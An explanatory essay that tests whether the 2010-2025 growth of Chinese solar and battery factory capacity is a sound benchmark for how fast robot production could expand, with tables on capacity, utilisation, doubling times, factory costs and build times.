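# Solar and battery factory growth as a benchmark for how fast robot production could expand

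## What is the benchmark, and why is it applied to robots?

Between 2010 and 2025, China's capacity to manufacture solar panels and lithium-ion battery cells doubled roughly every two to three years. Forecasters use that record as a benchmark for how fast production could grow for robots able to do most of the manual work that people do. Such robots barely exist yet. If they arrived, manufacturers would have to build them in large numbers, and solar panels and batteries are recent examples of factory capacity growing quickly.

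The benchmark largely reflects China's record. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in its *Special Report on Solar PV Global Supply Chains* (2022), put China's share above 80% at every stage of panel manufacturing. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's *Global Supply Chain Report* (2025) gives about 85% for finished panels and over 90% for the earlier stages. Anyone who applies the benchmark to robot factories in Ohio or Bavaria is therefore also making an assumption about how closely conditions there match China's.

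### Making a panel and a battery cell

More than 95% of solar panels use crystalline silicon, and manufacturers make these panels in four stages. In the first, a furnace heats quartz with carbon to produce silicon that is a little over 98% pure. This is far too impure for a solar panel, so a chemical plant turns the silicon into a gas and deposits it as polysilicon, a solid that is at least 99.9999% pure. In the second stage, manufacturers melt the polysilicon, grow it into a large crystal and saw the crystal into thin slices called wafers. In the third, a factory turns each wafer into a cell, the part that converts light into current, by texturing its surface, adding traces of other elements and printing silver contacts on it. In the fourth, an assembly plant wires the cells together, seals them in plastic behind glass and adds a frame to make a module, commonly called a panel. A typical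 panel for a solar farm delivered 400 to 500 watts in 2021, so a gigawatt (GW, a billion watts) of panels means 2 to 2.5 million of them.

A lithium-ion cell stores energy by moving lithium between two electrodes. *Advancing Battery Manufacturing* (Koh, Burrow and colleagues, 2026) divides cell production into electrode making, assembly, formation and testing. *Cost modeling for the GWh-scale production of modern lithium-ion battery cells* (Lechner, Kollenda and colleagues, 2024) gives speeds for each step in a model German plant. A machine spreads a slurry of active material onto metal foil that runs past at 80 metres a minute. Ovens dry the foil, rollers compact it and blades slit it into strips. Other machines, in a room with very dry air, wind two strips together with a plastic separator between them, put the roll into a can and add electrolyte, the liquid that carries the lithium. The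 electrolyte takes about six hours to soak in. Formation, a first controlled charge and discharge, takes another eight hours and grows a protective film on one electrode. The cells then rest for ten days, and a voltage that drops too far in that time indicates a hidden fault.

Those long waits mean a battery plant needs a lot of space, but they don't have to limit its output. A welding station in the model plant handles 18 cells a minute, or 1,080 an hour. A formation tower holds 800 cells for eight hours each, so it finishes 100 an hour. One welding station can therefore keep about eleven towers busy, with some 260,000 more cells resting after formation at any moment. Nekahi, Feyzi and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced lithium-ion battery process manufacturing equipment for gigafactories*, attribute about a third of manufacturing cost, excluding materials, to formation and ageing. Much of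 the work of doubling such a plant is buying more of the same machines and finding room for them. The industry measures a plant's capacity in gigawatt-hours (GWh), the total energy that the cells it makes in a year can store. One GWh takes roughly five to nine million of the flat rectangular car cells that Lechner and colleagues modelled.

### Capacity, output and installed base

"The solar industry doubled" can mean several things. Nameplate capacity is what a factory could make in a year if it ran at its full designed rate. Output is what it actually made that year. Utilisation is output divided by nameplate capacity. The installed base is everything in use at a given time, regardless of when it was made.

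A hypothetical panel factory shows how far these can diverge. Its customers install every panel in the year it is made, and no panel wears out. The figures are in megawatts (MW), and 1,000 MW equals one gigawatt.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nameplate capacity (MW a year) | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Output (MW) | 80 | 120 | 180 |
| Utilisation | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| Installed base at year's end (MW) | 200 | 320 | 500 |

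In year 2 the owner opens a second production line. Capacity doubles, but the crew is still learning to run the line, so output rises by only 50% and utilisation drops by a quarter. In year 3 the owner adds no capacity, but output rises by another 50% because the second line now works properly. The installed base grows by 60% in year 2 and 56% in year 3. Growth in year 2 could therefore be accurately reported as 100% (capacity), 60% (installed base) or 50% (output).

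Real gaps between capacity and output have been at least as wide. According to the IEA, utilisation of the world's solar wafer factories fell from 85% in 2016 to 50% in 2021, so the ratio of capacity to output rose 1.7-fold. Cell factories ran at around 45% in 2021. Weak demand relative to supply explains much of this, but new plants also take time to reach full speed. Nameplate totals also include ageing lines, and 30–40% of capacity at the end of 2021 dated from before 2018 and might have needed refitting to make current products. Nekahi and colleagues report that many new battery plants also run below capacity, which they blame on raw material shortages, uneven demand and slow start-ups.

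Even the nameplate figure depends on whether it includes the spare capacity that covers breakdowns. Lechner and colleagues model a plant that makes 10 GWh a year, though its machines could in theory make 25% more. The plant runs at 100% of capacity if its nameplate figure is 10 GWh, but at 80% if the spare capacity is included and the figure is 12.5 GWh.

Solar capacity figures also depend on which stage of production is counted. At the end of 2021 the world could make enough polysilicon for about 250 GW of panels a year, wafers for a little over 360 GW, cells for almost 410 GW and modules for 460 GW. Each stage needs the output of the one before it, so once stocks run out, the stage with the least capacity limits the whole chain. The module figure, which sounds like "panel capacity", therefore overstates how many panels the world could keep making.

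Doubling time puts growth rates on a scale that is easy to compare. It is the number of years a quantity takes to double at a steady yearly growth rate *g*:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

Growth of 26% a year means doubling every three years, 32% every two and a half, and 41% every two. If output grew at a steady rate for long enough, capacity and the installed base would approach the same growth rate, provided that utilisation and product lifetimes stayed constant. The three growth rates diverge when growth speeds up or stalls, which is usually when people are most interested in them.

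The installed base of robots determines how much work they can do this year, and output determines how many are added to it. The solar and battery benchmark mainly describes factory capacity, which limits output.

### Why forecasters want a yardstick

Some writers expect advanced AI to set off an industrial explosion, a period of very fast physical growth in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, compared with once every few decades today. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats a robot population that doubles within months as a serious possibility.

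Familiar industries grow much more slowly than a doubling every year. Factories built about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, and on the trend since 2022 that number doubles only about every eight years, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI. Doubling times of one year and eight years leave a wide range of possible growth rates between them. Solar panels and batteries fall within that range, and their growth is a matter of record.

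People already apply individual parts of the solar and battery record to robots. Solar costs have fallen 20% with each doubling of production, and Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, takes the same rate as a reasonable guess for humanoids, robots of roughly human form. Denain and Rivière compare the Chinese firms now entering the market for reducers, the precision gearboxes in robot joints, with those that disrupted the solar and car battery industries. Neither comparison establishes how fast robot production will grow. Even a cost curve only describes how the price changes as production grows, so the growth rate has to be estimated separately.

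The speed of growth matters for the balance of power between countries because weapons are made in factories. Binder points out that if an economy doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival. With a doubling time of two and a half years, the same head start gives it about 1.7 times as much. That is still a large advantage, but a rival that started with a bigger industrial base might cancel it.

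The doubling time also matters for living standards. Binder estimates that giving everyone the material life of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Tenfold growth is about 3.3 doublings, which would take a little over three years if output doubled every year, a little over eight if it doubled every two and a half years, and more than 80 if it doubled every 25 years. These figures leave out the years needed to get an automated economy started and the share of its output that would go into new factories instead of homes.

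How fast robot production grows also affects how long AI systems would depend on human labour. Even very capable software needs chips and electricity, and for now people build and repair the plants that supply both. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026), a mathematical study of robot populations, starts from a regime in which robots exist only because human-organised industry keeps making them. In the next regime, robots contribute to production, but still less than the human-organised baseline. Faster growth in robot numbers would shorten the time in which people could slow that growth by withholding their work.

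### The inference

Set out in steps, the argument from solar and batteries to robots runs as follows.

1. Between 2010 and 2025, China's capacity to make solar panels and lithium-ion cells doubled about every two to three years.
2. Robots are also factory-made goods, and other factories make their parts.
3. So robot production could grow at least that fast, or at most that fast.

The last step contains two claims, and people switch between them. A forecaster could accept both or neither. Under the "at least" claim, the benchmark is a floor, because if other industries grew this fast, a robot industry with eager buyers could too. This assumes that robots are no harder to scale than panels or cells, and that money and demand would be no weaker. Under the "at most" claim, the benchmark is a ceiling, because solar and batteries were exceptionally favourable cases that robots will not beat. Supporting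 this claim requires a reason to think that solar and battery firms were expanding near the limit of what is physically possible, rather than the limit of what they could sell or finance.

Robotic arms are made in factories, but their production takes eight years to double, so factory production does not guarantee rapid growth. Nor is the benchmark a strict ceiling, since humanoid production has recently doubled every six months, which is much faster. Denain and Rivière warn against reading much into that, because the world made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. It is also easier to raise production from hundreds to thousands than from 500,000 to a million. The benchmark therefore supports a narrower claim about an industry that is already large and whose product many people want to buy.

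The argument has two further gaps. Its first step is about capacity and its last is about production, so it assumes that utilisation holds up, which it did not in solar. The solar and battery record also comes from factories that people designed, built and staffed. Denain and Rivière assume the same for robot factories and mostly set aside the possibility that robots help to build robots, but Binder's one-year figure depends on that possibility. The benchmark could therefore be a fair guide to the early years of robot production but a poor one later.

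The gap between the candidate rates looks modest until it compounds.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 9% | 2.4-fold |
| 3 years | 26% | 10-fold |
| 2.5 years | 32% | 16-fold |
| 2 years | 41% | 32-fold |
| 1 year | 100% | 1,024-fold |

If yearly output of humanoids doubled every two and a half years from the 16,000 made in 2025, it would reach 256,000 in 2035, less than half the number of robotic arms already made each year. Doubling every year would bring it to about 16 million. Even within the benchmark's range of doubling times, from two years to three, the ten-year result varies by a factor of three.

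## How fast did solar and battery capacity double between 2010 and 2025?

The benchmark is roughly right for solar over periods of about ten years, in which factory capacity doubled every two to three years, but it is often badly wrong over shorter periods. Global module manufacturing capacity grew by only 9% a year between 2011 and 2014, which implies a doubling time of eight years. Between 2020 and 2023 it grew by 50% a year, which implies 1.7 years. The evidence for batteries covers fewer years and suggests an average doubling time closer to two years than three.

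Most Chinese solar figures come from the China Photovoltaic Industry Association (CPIA). They appear in English in surveys by the Photovoltaic Power Systems Programme (IEA PVPS), a research network within the IEA.

### Modules from 2010 to 2025

The longest record is for modules. *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications* (Masson, de l'Epine and colleagues, 2025) gives world capacity and output up to 2024, and China's figures for 2024. China's earlier figures in the table below come from IEA PVPS reports: *China National Photovoltaic Status Report 2012* (2013), IEA PVPS (2016) for 2015, *National Survey Report of PV Power Applications in China* (2021) for 2020, and IEA PVPS (2025) for 2023. The 2025 figures are CPIA's, from TaiyangNews' *China Solar PV News Snippets*. All quantities are in gigawatts.

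| Year | China: capacity | China: output | China: utilisation | World: capacity | World: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | – | about 9 | – | 34.8 | 21.4 |
| 2012 | over 40 | 23 | under 58% | 58 | 36.5 |
| 2015 | 71 | 45.8 | 65% | 93.7 | 62.7 |
| 2020 | 244.3 | 124.6 | 51% | 326.7 | 179.5 |
| 2023 | 920 | 518.1 | 56% | 1,103 | 612.2 |
| 2024 | 1,156 | 627 | 54% | 1,405.3 | 725.9 |
| 2025 | 1,089.4 | 574.5 | 53% | 1,430.2 | 693.6 |

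China's 2010 module output of 8.7 GW is inferred from IEA PVPS (2012), which put the country's 2011 output at 21 GW, up 141% from the year before. The table has no Chinese capacity for 2010, so any calculation over the full fifteen years has to use world capacity. The 2015 output figure includes about 2 GW from outside the Chinese mainland.

For example, China's capacity rose from 71 GW in 2015 to 244.3 GW in 2020, a factor of 3.44. That is equivalent to steady growth of 28% a year, since 3.44^(1/5) = 1.28. The doubling time is therefore ln 2 / ln 1.28 = 0.693 / 0.247 = 2.8 years. The next table repeats the calculation for each period, with doubling times in years and yearly growth in brackets.

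| Period | China: capacity | China: output | World: capacity | World: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2015 | at least 3.6 (from 2012) | 2.1 (39%) | 3.5 (22%) | 3.2 (24%) |
| 2015–2020 | 2.8 (28%) | 3.5 (22%) | 2.8 (28%) | 3.3 (23%) |
| 2020–2023 | 1.6 (56%) | 1.5 (61%) | 1.7 (50%) | 1.7 (51%) |
| 2023–2024 | 3.0 (26%) | 3.6 (21%) | 2.9 (27%) | 4.1 (19%) |
| 2024–2025 | fell 5.8% | fell 8.4% | 23 (3%) | fell 4.4% |
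| Whole period | at least 2.7 (from 2012) | 2.5 (32%) | 2.8 (28%) | 3.0 (26%) |

The bottom row supports the benchmark, but its growth rate is an average over a slump and a boom. China's module capacity grew about 27-fold between 2012 and 2025, or 4.8 doublings. About 1.9 of those doublings came between 2020 and 2023.

Output fits the benchmark less well than capacity does. Between 2015 and 2020 China's utilisation fell from 65% to 51%, so output took 3.5 years to double while capacity took 2.8. China's output looks faster over the whole period, doubling every 2.5 years, but that result depends on a weak figure for 2010. Starting from 2011 gives 2.9 years. The 2010 figure, 8.7 GW, may also be too low. Solar Power Management, a trade magazine, reported that China and Taiwan together made 63% of the world's 23 GW of cells that year, or about 14.5 GW. Taiwan's share and the difference between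 cells and modules may account for some of this large gap.

### Does the start year matter?

The choice of start year matters little if the period is long enough. The world data include six ten-year periods, from 2010–2020 to 2015–2025. Capacity doubled every 2.3 to 3.1 years, depending on the period, and output doubled every 2.5 to 3.7 years. In two of the six periods, the doubling time for output falls outside the benchmark's range.

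Three-year trends are much less reliable. World module capacity grew from 52 GW to 67 GW in the three years to 2014. Continuing that growth rate for a decade would have given about 160 GW in 2024, but actual capacity was almost nine times as large. Continuing the much faster growth of the three years to 2023 would have given nearly 2,500 GW by 2025, about 70% more than the industry had.

Robotic arms now double about every eight years, roughly the same growth rate as solar module capacity between 2011 and 2014. The solar record shows that a few years of slow growth are weak evidence about the next ten. It doesn't show that growth in robotic arms is about to accelerate, since many industries that grow slowly continue to do so.

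### Wafers, cells and polysilicon

Capacity at the earlier stages of production grew somewhat faster than module capacity. The table gives China's capacity in gigawatts.

| Stage | 2012 | 2015 | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Doubling time, 2015–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 40 | 64.3 | 240 | 953.6 | 1,349 | about 1,500 | 2.0 years |
| Cells | over 40 | 53 | 201.2 | 929.9 | 1,302 | about 1,400 | 1.9 years |
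| Modules | over 40 | 71 | 244.3 | 920 | 1,156 | 1,089.4 | 2.2 years |

The 2025 figures for wafers and cells are somewhat uncertain because they come from an AI-generated summary attached to Caixin Global's *China’s New Solar Power Capacity to Drop for First Time* (2026). They are consistent with the 2024 figures, since applying the summary's growth rates of 11% and 7% gives almost exactly these totals. From 2015 to 2025, the doubling times were 2.2 years for wafers, 2.1 for cells and 2.5 for modules. The benchmark therefore holds at all three stages, although cells are near its fast end. Cells also had the worst slump, with capacity growing by less than 10% a year from 2012 to 2015, a doubling time of more than seven years.

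Polysilicon is harder to compare because the industry measures it in tonnes. China could make 85,000 tonnes a year in 2010, according to IEA PVPS's *National Survey Report of PV Power Applications in China 2013* (2014), and 2.3 million tonnes in 2023, a doubling every 2.7 years. But making one watt of solar cell took only about 2 grams of polysilicon in 2024, down from 5.6 grams in 2015, as Masson and colleagues report. Over those nine years, China's polysilicon output rose 11-fold in tonnes, from 165,000 to 1.82 million, doubling every 2.6 years. The watts of cells that this output could supply rose about 31-fold, doubling every 1.8 years.

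At the end of 2021, polysilicon limited the output of the whole solar supply chain to about 250 GW, on the IEA's figures. By the end of 2024, world polysilicon capacity was enough for 1,625 GW, more than at any other stage, and wafers had become the narrowest stage at 1,395 GW. The limit on the chain therefore rose more than fivefold in three years, doubling every 1.2 years, while module capacity doubled every 1.9. The 2021 and 2024 figures come from different organisations, so the exact rate is uncertain. Still, module capacity probably understates how quickly the industry's usable capacity grew in those years, because much of the building went into removing a bottleneck earlier in the chain.

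### Capacity that makes nothing

Solar factories have produced much less than their nameplate capacity. In the years between 1993 and 2024 for which Masson and colleagues give figures, the world's module factories ran at between 48% and 74% of capacity, with the peak in 2016. The IEA's *Energy Technology Perspectives 2026* estimates that solar manufacturing capacity in 2024 was more than double world demand, and battery cell capacity more than triple.

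Smaller firms own a disproportionate share of the idle capacity. In 2023 China's ten largest polysilicon makers had 82% of the country's capacity and made 95% of its output, according to IEA PVPS. This implies utilisation of about 75% for the top ten and 16% for everyone else. The gap was smaller in cell making in 2013, when the ten largest producers ran at about 80% of capacity and the rest at about 47%. National capacity totals count a gigawatt at a struggling firm the same as one at a leading firm, although the struggling firm's gigawatt may produce very little.

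Some of that capacity is obsolete. The share of the world's cells that used a design called PERC fell from about 64% in 2023 to about 20% in 2024, because manufacturers had moved to a more efficient design called TOPCon. PERC production dropped from roughly 410 GW to 150 GW, so lines that had made some 260 GW of cells in 2023 were idle, closed or converted a year later. If all of them had stayed in the statistics as idle PERC lines, they would have made up 18% of world cell capacity in 2024. The true share must be lower, since firms can refit old lines. TaiyangNews reports that TCL Solar is spending 2.6 billion yuan to move 20 GW of cell lines and 25 GW of module lines from TOPCon to a still newer design. Such refits can keep a factory competitive without adding much to its nameplate capacity.

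Totals can also change because statisticians count different firms. China's polysilicon capacity apparently fell by 24% in 2013, from 190,000 tonnes to 144,000, but the 2012 figure in IEA PVPS's survey covers more than 50 firms with capacity, while the 2013 figure covers 16 firms in operation. Some of the fall may come from leaving out plants that had already stopped operating.

Capacity figures are also biased in the other direction, because more efficient cells raise a factory's capacity without any new production lines. China's cell capacity rose from a little over 40 GW in 2012 to about 42 GW in 2013, and IEA PVPS attributes the rise mainly to efficiency. Most cell makers were losing money that year, and few were building new lines. The average efficiency of multicrystalline cells, then the most common kind, rose from 17.1% to 17.8%, and that of single-crystal cells from 18.3% to 19.3%.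 A line making the same number of cells therefore gained about 4 to 5% in gigawatts, enough to account for roughly the whole national increase.

By 2023 the average PERC cell converted 23.4% of the light that reached it into electricity, about a third more than the average Chinese cell in 2012. Because of these efficiency gains, China's module capacity grew about 23-fold in watts over those eleven years but only about 17-fold in panel area. It doubled every 2.4 years measured in watts and every 2.7 years measured in area. Most of the growth was therefore extra production, although the figures in watts slightly overstate it.

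### Where the estimates disagree

Estimates of solar manufacturing capacity at the end of 2025 are close for modules but much further apart for cells and wafers. The *International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics* (ITRPV), a yearly report with input from 38 companies and institutes, puts world module capacity above 1,460 GW, within about 2% of CPIA's 1,430 GW. TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025* gives the roadmap's world capacity as just over 1,260 GW for cells and 1,230 GW for wafers, below the 1,400 GW and 1,500 GW in the Caixin Global summary for China alone.

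China's capacity can't exceed the world's, so the two sets of figures must define capacity differently, or one of them is wrong. The roadmap may leave out idle lines that the Chinese totals include, but this is a guess. The bottleneck appears to be wafers on the roadmap's figures but modules on the Chinese figures.

Estimates made during the boom differed even more. In September 2023 the consultancy Clean Energy Associates expected world module capacity to reach 866 GW by the end of the year, more than double the level of a year earlier, according to PV Tech's *Module capacity to more than double in 2023, reaches 1TW in 2024* (2023). Masson and colleagues put capacity at 1,103 GW on the same date, up 54% from 717 GW a year earlier. The consultancy's total is lower but implies a doubling in less than a year, compared with 1.6 years in the other series. The choice of tracker and year can therefore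 make growth look much faster.

CPIA has revised its own figures. It first estimated China's 2023 module output at 499 GW (TaiyangNews, *Chinese Solar Industry To Get Bigger & Better In 2024*, 2024) and later raised this to 518 GW. It raised its estimate for cells by more, from 545 GW to 591 GW. Discrepancies are proportionally larger in the early years. IEA PVPS put China's 2011 cell output at 13 GW in one report and at 19.8 GW in the next year's.

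Differences between estimates of world solar cell output in 2010 have little effect on the doubling time over the next 15 years. PV Tech's *Photon International survey sees solar cell production potentially increasing 80% to 67GW* (2011) gives 2010 output as 27.2 GW, which is 18% above Solar Power Management's 23 GW. Output in 2025 was 757 GW, so it doubled every 3.1 years from the higher starting point and every 3.0 years from the lower one.

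Sources also disagree about China's solar output in 2024, but this has little effect on the long-run growth rate. The IEA says that output rose thirteen-fold over the past decade to "almost half a terawatt", well below CPIA's 627 GW of modules, but CPIA's figures show similar growth, 13.7-fold between 2015 and 2024. Over a single year, an error of a few per cent matters more because it can make slow growth look like a fall.

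### Solar in 2025

China's solar module capacity fell by 5.8% in 2025, to 1,089.4 GW, and its module output fell by 8.4%, to 574.5 GW, after manufacturers had built far more than buyers would take. CPIA revised its 2023 module figure up by about 4%, and a similar revision for 2025 would cut the fall in output by about half.

The usual measure of utilisation fell only slightly during the downturn, from 56% in 2023 to 54% in 2024 and 53% in 2025. This is partly because it divides a whole year's output by capacity on the last day of the year. During a boom, many of the factories counted have only just opened and could not have produced much. A fairer measure divides output by the average of capacity at the start and end of the year. China began 2023 with about 552 GW of module capacity and ended it with 920 GW, an average of 736 GW, so its factories ran at about 70%. The same calculation gives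 60% for 2024 and 51% for 2025, a fall of nearly 20 percentage points in two years.

Capacity fell at only one stage and in only one country. If the figures in Caixin Global's summary are right, China's wafer and cell capacity still grew, but at rates that would take about seven and ten years, respectively, to double it. Outside China, module capacity rose 47%, from about 232 GW to 341 GW, according to CPIA, while output rose only about 21%. Capacity outside China was therefore growing almost as fast as China's had in the boom years, though from a much smaller base.

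### Batteries

Capacity figures for lithium-ion cells are firm only for the last two years. The IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) puts global nameplate capacity at more than 4 terawatt-hours (TWh, a thousand gigawatt-hours) at the end of 2025, up roughly 30% in a year. China has over 80% of it. The previous year's levels can be estimated from the IEA's growth rates and shares. The table also includes deployment, meaning the batteries in electric vehicles sold that year, as a partial guide to output.

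| | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth, 2024–2025 | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World capacity (TWh a year) | – | about 3.1 | over 4 | about 30% | 2.6 years |
| China's capacity (TWh a year) | – | about 2.6 | over 3.2 | just over 25% | 3.1 years |
| World deployment in electric vehicles (TWh) | under 0.17 | about 0.9 | 1.2 | almost 30% | 2.7 years |

Based on growth in 2025 alone, the world's doubling time is within the benchmark's range and China's is at the slow end. Battery deployment in electric vehicles grew faster over a longer period. It rose more than sevenfold in the five years from 2020, which means it doubled at least every 1.8 years on average. Deployment gives some indication of how much the factories made and sold, but it excludes cells for phones, laptops and power grids, and it doesn't measure factory capacity.

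The industry's current size gives a rough check on its earlier growth. If China's battery capacity had doubled every three years since 2010, it would have grown 32-fold, which implies that China could already make about 100 GWh of cells a year in 2010. That is enough for 1.7 million electric cars with batteries of the size now usual in China. Such a high starting capacity is hard to believe, because the Nissan Leaf, which later became the first electric car to pass 100,000 sales, was only launched that year, and most other uses for lithium-ion cells were in small electronics. Doubling every two years would imply about 18 GWh in 2010, which is more plausible. This is an inference from the size of the market and can't replace a yearly series, but it suggests that the average pace was close to the fast end of the range.

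Battery manufacturing capacity grew fastest in 2025 where the industry is small. It rose by about 50% in the European Union and the United States, which each have only 6–7% of the world total, and almost doubled in countries outside China, the EU and the US. A forecast based on the US growth rate that year would have a doubling time of 1.7 years, just over half of China's, but from a base less than a tenth as large.

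As in solar, capacity is well ahead of use. Electric vehicles accounted for more than 70% of battery deployment in 2025, so total deployment was at most about 1.7 TWh. The world's factories could in principle have made at least 2.3 times as much. One reason for the gap is weak demand. Another is that most battery plants can take more than five years from the start of operations to get close to their nominal output, according to the IEA. New entrants generally take longer than established firms. Even experienced firms take longer in regions where the industry is young, because specialised workers and equipment makers are not on hand to fix problems quickly.

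Companies' shares of battery capacity and production can differ widely. Excluding joint ventures with Asian producers, companies headquartered in North America own more than 35% of US nameplate capacity but made only about 3% of the batteries in electric vehicles sold in 2025. Tesla, which owns much of that capacity, began producing cells at large scale only in 2023 and still buys most of its batteries from other companies.

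Most factories in an industry that grows this fast are new, so a five-year start-up period matters a great deal. At 30% growth a year, capacity rises 3.7-fold in five years. If no plants close, 73% of capacity is then less than five years old and has not had time to reach full speed. At China's growth rate of 25%, the share is 67%.

A simple model gives a sense of how much output this costs. Suppose that every plant's output climbs evenly from zero to its full nameplate rate over *T* years, that buyers take everything the plants make, and that capacity grows at a steady yearly rate *g*. Average utilisation across the industry is then

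utilisation = (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*), where *r* = ln(1 + *g*)

With *g* at 30% and *T* at five years, the result is 56%. An industry growing this fast would therefore use little more than half of its nameplate capacity even with unlimited demand. Battery factories used about 43% of theirs at most in 2025, if output was close to deployment. Slow start-ups could therefore explain much of the unused capacity, but not all of it. They probably explain less than the model implies, since over 80% of the capacity is in China, where plants should reach full output sooner.

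In the model, start-up delays lower the level of output but don't slow its growth, as long as capacity keeps growing at the same rate. When construction slows, output can keep rising for several years as recent plants approach full production. Many battery plants were still at that stage at the end of 2025, so battery output could keep growing for some time without new plants, provided there was demand for the cells.

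## How can an industry double its factories every two or three years?

An industry's capacity grows when firms open new plants faster than they close old ones. How much they can open in a year depends on how much they invest and on what a plant costs. Capacity growth therefore follows from an identity:

growth = investment / (capital cost per unit × existing capacity) − retirement rate

The capital cost per unit is the cost of building enough factory capacity to make one more gigawatt of solar or gigawatt-hour of batteries a year. The retirement rate is the share of existing capacity that closes each year.

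A hypothetical battery industry has 100 GWh of capacity and invests $2.4 billion a year in new plants. At $60 million per GWh, that pays for 40 GWh, or 40% of existing capacity. If 5% of capacity closes each year, capacity grows by 35% and would double in 2.3 years at that rate. If new plants cost half as much, the same investment would pay for 80 GWh, so capacity would grow by 75% and double in about 1.2 years. If plants cost the original amount but 15% of capacity closed each year, perhaps because the machines had become obsolete, capacity would grow by only 25% and take 3.1 years to double.

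These doubling times assume that investment grows as fast as capacity. After its first year, the imaginary industry has 135 GWh of capacity. Investing another $2.4 billion in the second year would add 40 GWh, but that is only 30% of existing capacity, so growth would slow to 25%. To keep growing at 35%, firms would have to invest $3.24 billion in the second year and $4.37 billion in the third.

Battery factory capacity grew by a smaller percentage in 2024 than in 2023, even though firms added slightly more of it. They added almost 780 GWh in 2023, which brought the world total to about 2.5 TWh, according to the IEA's *Advancing Clean Technology Manufacturing* (2024). In 2024 they added just over 800 GWh, according to later IEA figures. Because capacity at the start of the year had risen from about 1.7 TWh in 2023 to 2.5 TWh in 2024, growth fell from about 45% to 32%, ignoring closures.

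The need for more and more investment also limits how long such growth can last. Factories for clean energy technology, mostly solar and batteries, received about 0.7% of the world's total investment in 2023, already more than the steel industry received. If spending on them grew by 35% a year while total investment stayed the same, their share would reach 14% after ten years. An industry can double many times while it is small, but each further doubling requires a larger share of the world's investment unless plants become cheaper.

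### What factories cost

The IEA estimated capital costs from records of 320 solar factories and 340 battery factories, most of which began construction in the five years before the study. In China in 2023, the factories needed to make one more gigawatt of panels a year, from polysilicon to finished module, cost about $185–190 million. In the most expensive region, they cost $440 million. An investment that would expand capacity by 40% at the Chinese cost would expand it by only 17% at the higher cost.

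Some projects are cheaper than the Chinese average. JinkoSolar, one of the largest panel makers, announced a 56 GW plant that would house all four production stages at a projected cost of $7.8 billion, or $140 million per GW, though the final cost could be higher. Extending an existing plant also costs less than building on a new site. In China, polysilicon plants on new sites cost about two-thirds more per unit of capacity, so a country that already has many plants can add capacity more cheaply than a newcomer.

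The 2023 figures allow a rough check of the identity. The world invested about $80 billion in solar factories that year, enough for about 420 GW at $190 million per GW. Module capacity rose by 386 GW, according to figures from Masson and colleagues. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the IEA used its capital cost data to estimate the investment. Capacity at the other three stages also grew by different amounts.

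#### How much did cheaper plants contribute?

In China, the cost of building cell and module plants fell by about 35% per unit of capacity between 2020 and 2023, while the cost of polysilicon and wafer plants on new sites stayed about the same. Cell plants account for 35–45% of the cost of building the whole chain. If cell and module plants together account for 40–60% at the 2023 costs, the whole chain became 18–24% cheaper to build, and the same money bought 1.2 to 1.3 times as much capacity.

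Cheaper plants explain only 0.3 to 0.4 of the 1.9 doublings in China's module capacity over those three years, and higher spending explains the rest. This calculation assumes that yearly additions grew in step with capacity. Growth was speeding up, so additions probably grew faster than capacity, which would make the contribution of cheaper plants even smaller. Investment totals also suggest that higher spending mattered more. China invested a little over $50 billion in solar factories between 2011 and mid-2022, according to the IEA's *China currently dominates global solar PV supply chains* (2022), and the world invested more than that in 2023 alone.

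Cheaper plants may have mattered more in the 2010s, but the IEA warns that data on factory costs are scarce and that published figures often don't make clear whether they include land or financing. Cells became about a third more efficient between 2012 and 2023. That alone would have cut the cost of a production line per gigawatt by a quarter, even if the total cost of building the line had stayed the same.

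No comparable series exists for battery plants. A rough substitute is to divide each year's investment by the capacity that opened the following year, since nearly 70% of battery factory investment in 2023 went to plants due to open in 2024. The table combines figures from two IEA reports, with the investment totals for 2022 and 2024 inferred from growth rates.

| Year of investment | Investment ($ billion) | Capacity opened the next year (GWh) | Cost per GWh ($ million) |
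|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 69 | almost 780 | 88 |
| 2023 | 110 | over 800 | 137 |
| 2024 | about 130 | about 1,300 | 100 |

The three years together average about $107 million per GWh. The estimates for single years vary too much to show a trend, mainly because plants don't all open exactly a year after firms pay for them. The average is well above the $60 million in the invented example because it includes plants that make electrode materials, which account for about a fifth of the cost, and because it mixes Chinese plants with much more expensive ones in Europe and the United States.

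#### Cheap factories, valuable output

Solar factories are cheap compared with what they sell. Modules sold for an average of about $250 million per GW in 2023. At that price, a Chinese chain of plants running at full capacity could sell modules worth its own construction cost in about nine months.

Most of that revenue went on materials and energy. The IEA put the cost of making a gigawatt of modules in China at about $160 million, which left a surplus of at most $90 million. The world's module factories ran at roughly 60% of capacity, so reinvesting the entire surplus would have paid for growth of about 28% a year, before closures. Capacity grew by 54%, so much of the money came from sources other than current earnings. By the end of 2023 the price had fallen to about $100 million per GW. Even the best Chinese plants had costs of about $125 million per GW in March 2024, so they had no surplus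 to reinvest.

### How long a factory takes to build

Build times vary more between stages of production than capital costs do. Most of the build times below come from the IEA's *Securing clean energy technology supply chains* (2022).

| Project | Time until production starts |
|---|---|
| Polysilicon plant | 12 to 40 months |
| Wafer plant | Less than for polysilicon, and similar across countries |
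| Cell or module plant | 4 to 12 months in most countries, 3 to 4 months at best in China |
| Battery cell plant | Under a year (CATL in China) to four years (Northvolt in Sweden) |
| Car plant | 8 months to the first trial cars (Tesla in Shanghai) |
| Mine | Over 16 years on average, from discovery |

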